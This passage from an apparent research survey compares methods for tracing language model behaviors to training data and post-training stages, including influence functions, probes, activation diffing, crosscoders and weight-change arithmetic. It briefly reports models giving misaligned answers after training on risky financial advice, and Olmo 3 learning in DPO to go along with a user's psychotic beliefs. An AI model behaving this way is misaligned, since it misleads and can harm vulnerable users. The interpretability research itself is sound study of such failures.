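Results on SFT data are weaker. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that recent studies have found only weak agreement between influence estimates and the effects of changing a language model's data. Rosser and Lee also compared methods on their mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations, using each method to select half of the examples for removal and then retraining.

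| How they chose the examples to remove | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| No removal | 18.7% |
| At random | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC, an approximate influence function | 12.2% |
| A probe trained on the model's internal activity | 2.7% |
| A language model judge | 0% |

The influence function, which took the most computing time of the methods tested, barely beat removing examples at random. *Concept Influence* (2026) suggests why probes can be competitive. It measures an example's influence on a concept inside the model rather than on one output, and finds that simple probes approximate this with less than a tenth of the compute.

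On ordinary SFT data, removing examples had clearly reduced only one behavior, refusal. Rosser and Lee also tested the reverse by adding the top-ranked quarter of the full dataset to the coding-only training. This brought refusals back, so those examples were sufficient to produce refusal in that setting.

*Where do LLM values come from*, a 2026 post, raises a more basic objection, which is that ranking preference pairs doesn't explain why one kind outweighed another. In its example, Olmo 3 learned during DPO to go along with a user's psychotic beliefs. The top-ranked pair favored compliance, as expected, but the lowest-ranked pair favored refusal. The researchers tried instead to predict how DPO and SFT datasets would change a model's ranking of 265 values, and called their results "somewhat inconclusive". Much of what they could predict was whether the model would refuse more or less.

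RL is the least studied stage. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls this a critical gap and proposes influence scores for individual rollouts, which it uses to filter out spurious reasoning. Tracing a final behavior to a rollout is harder, because removing one rollout changes the model, which then generates different rollouts. A score based on the saved rollouts leaves out that indirect effect.

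### Activation differences between checkpoints

Model diffing starts from the model instead of the data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens $j$, they averaged the difference in activity in a middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right)$$

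A tool called Patchscope then translated these differences into words. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", even though the web texts were unrelated to finance.

A GPT-5 agent given this information identified the broad subject of the training data for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions per model.

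Reading words off a difference gives only correlational evidence, so Minder and colleagues also intervened on the models. Adding the difference to a model's activity made its answers to unrelated prompts resemble the fine-tuning data. They also replaced the model's activity along the direction of this difference with the original model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. These interventions show that the direction affects what the model writes, but not which examples put it there, or whether the stage created the direction or made more use of an existing one.

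A production stage may leave much fainter traces. Every example in these fine-tuning sets shared a theme, and the researchers suspect that the models overfitted to it. Ordinary chat tuning left minimal or no detectable traces. When the team mixed in as much web text as fine-tuning data, no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for naming the broad subject. The 91% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on Olmo 3's SFT, whose examples are much more varied.

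Narrow training can also hide the effects of other stages. When the team compared fine-tuned assistants with their original base models, the difference reflected all of post-training, but the agent still identified the narrow topic about as well. Someone looking for the effects of SFT or DPO in such a comparison might mostly see those of the last small round of training.

### Shared feature dictionaries

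A feature dictionary breaks a model's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each one stands for a recognizable concept. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two checkpoints. On a given text, each feature $j$ has a single strength $a_j$ but a separate direction in each model:

$$h^{\text{before}} \approx \sum_j a_j\, d_j^{\text{before}} \qquad\qquad h^{\text{after}} \approx \sum_j a_j\, d_j^{\text{after}}$$

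If a feature's direction is close to zero before a stage and large afterwards, the stage may have introduced that feature. Comparing features this way could separate changes that an average difference would blend together, which makes it better suited to a varied stage like SFT.

The comparison is again correlational until researchers turn the feature up or down and measure the behavior. A feature can also look new because the dictionary failed to represent it in the earlier checkpoint. Minder and colleagues mention methodological problems with crosscoders that later versions try to correct.

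### Adding and subtracting weight changes

The weights of a finished model are the base model's weights plus the change made by each stage:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{SFT}} + \Delta_{\text{DPO}} + \Delta_{\text{RL}}$$

Researchers can therefore subtract one stage's weight change from the finished model, or scale it down, without any training. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on political opinions, halving the last stage's change flipped 59% of the Democratic answers in models that had previously leaned Republican, but only 1% in models that had already leaned Democratic. The preference clearly depended on the last stage's weight change in the first group, but not in the second.

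Subtracting the last stage's entire weight change gives back the previous checkpoint. Subtracting an earlier stage's change is less informative, because the later changes depend on the weights that stage produced. Suppose SFT moves a single weight from 0 to 6, and DPO then moves it half the remaining distance to 10, so it ends at 8. Subtracting SFT's change of 6 leaves 2. But if a developer skips SFT and runs DPO from 0, the weight ends at 5. Finding out what the pipeline would have produced without SFT therefore requires retraining.
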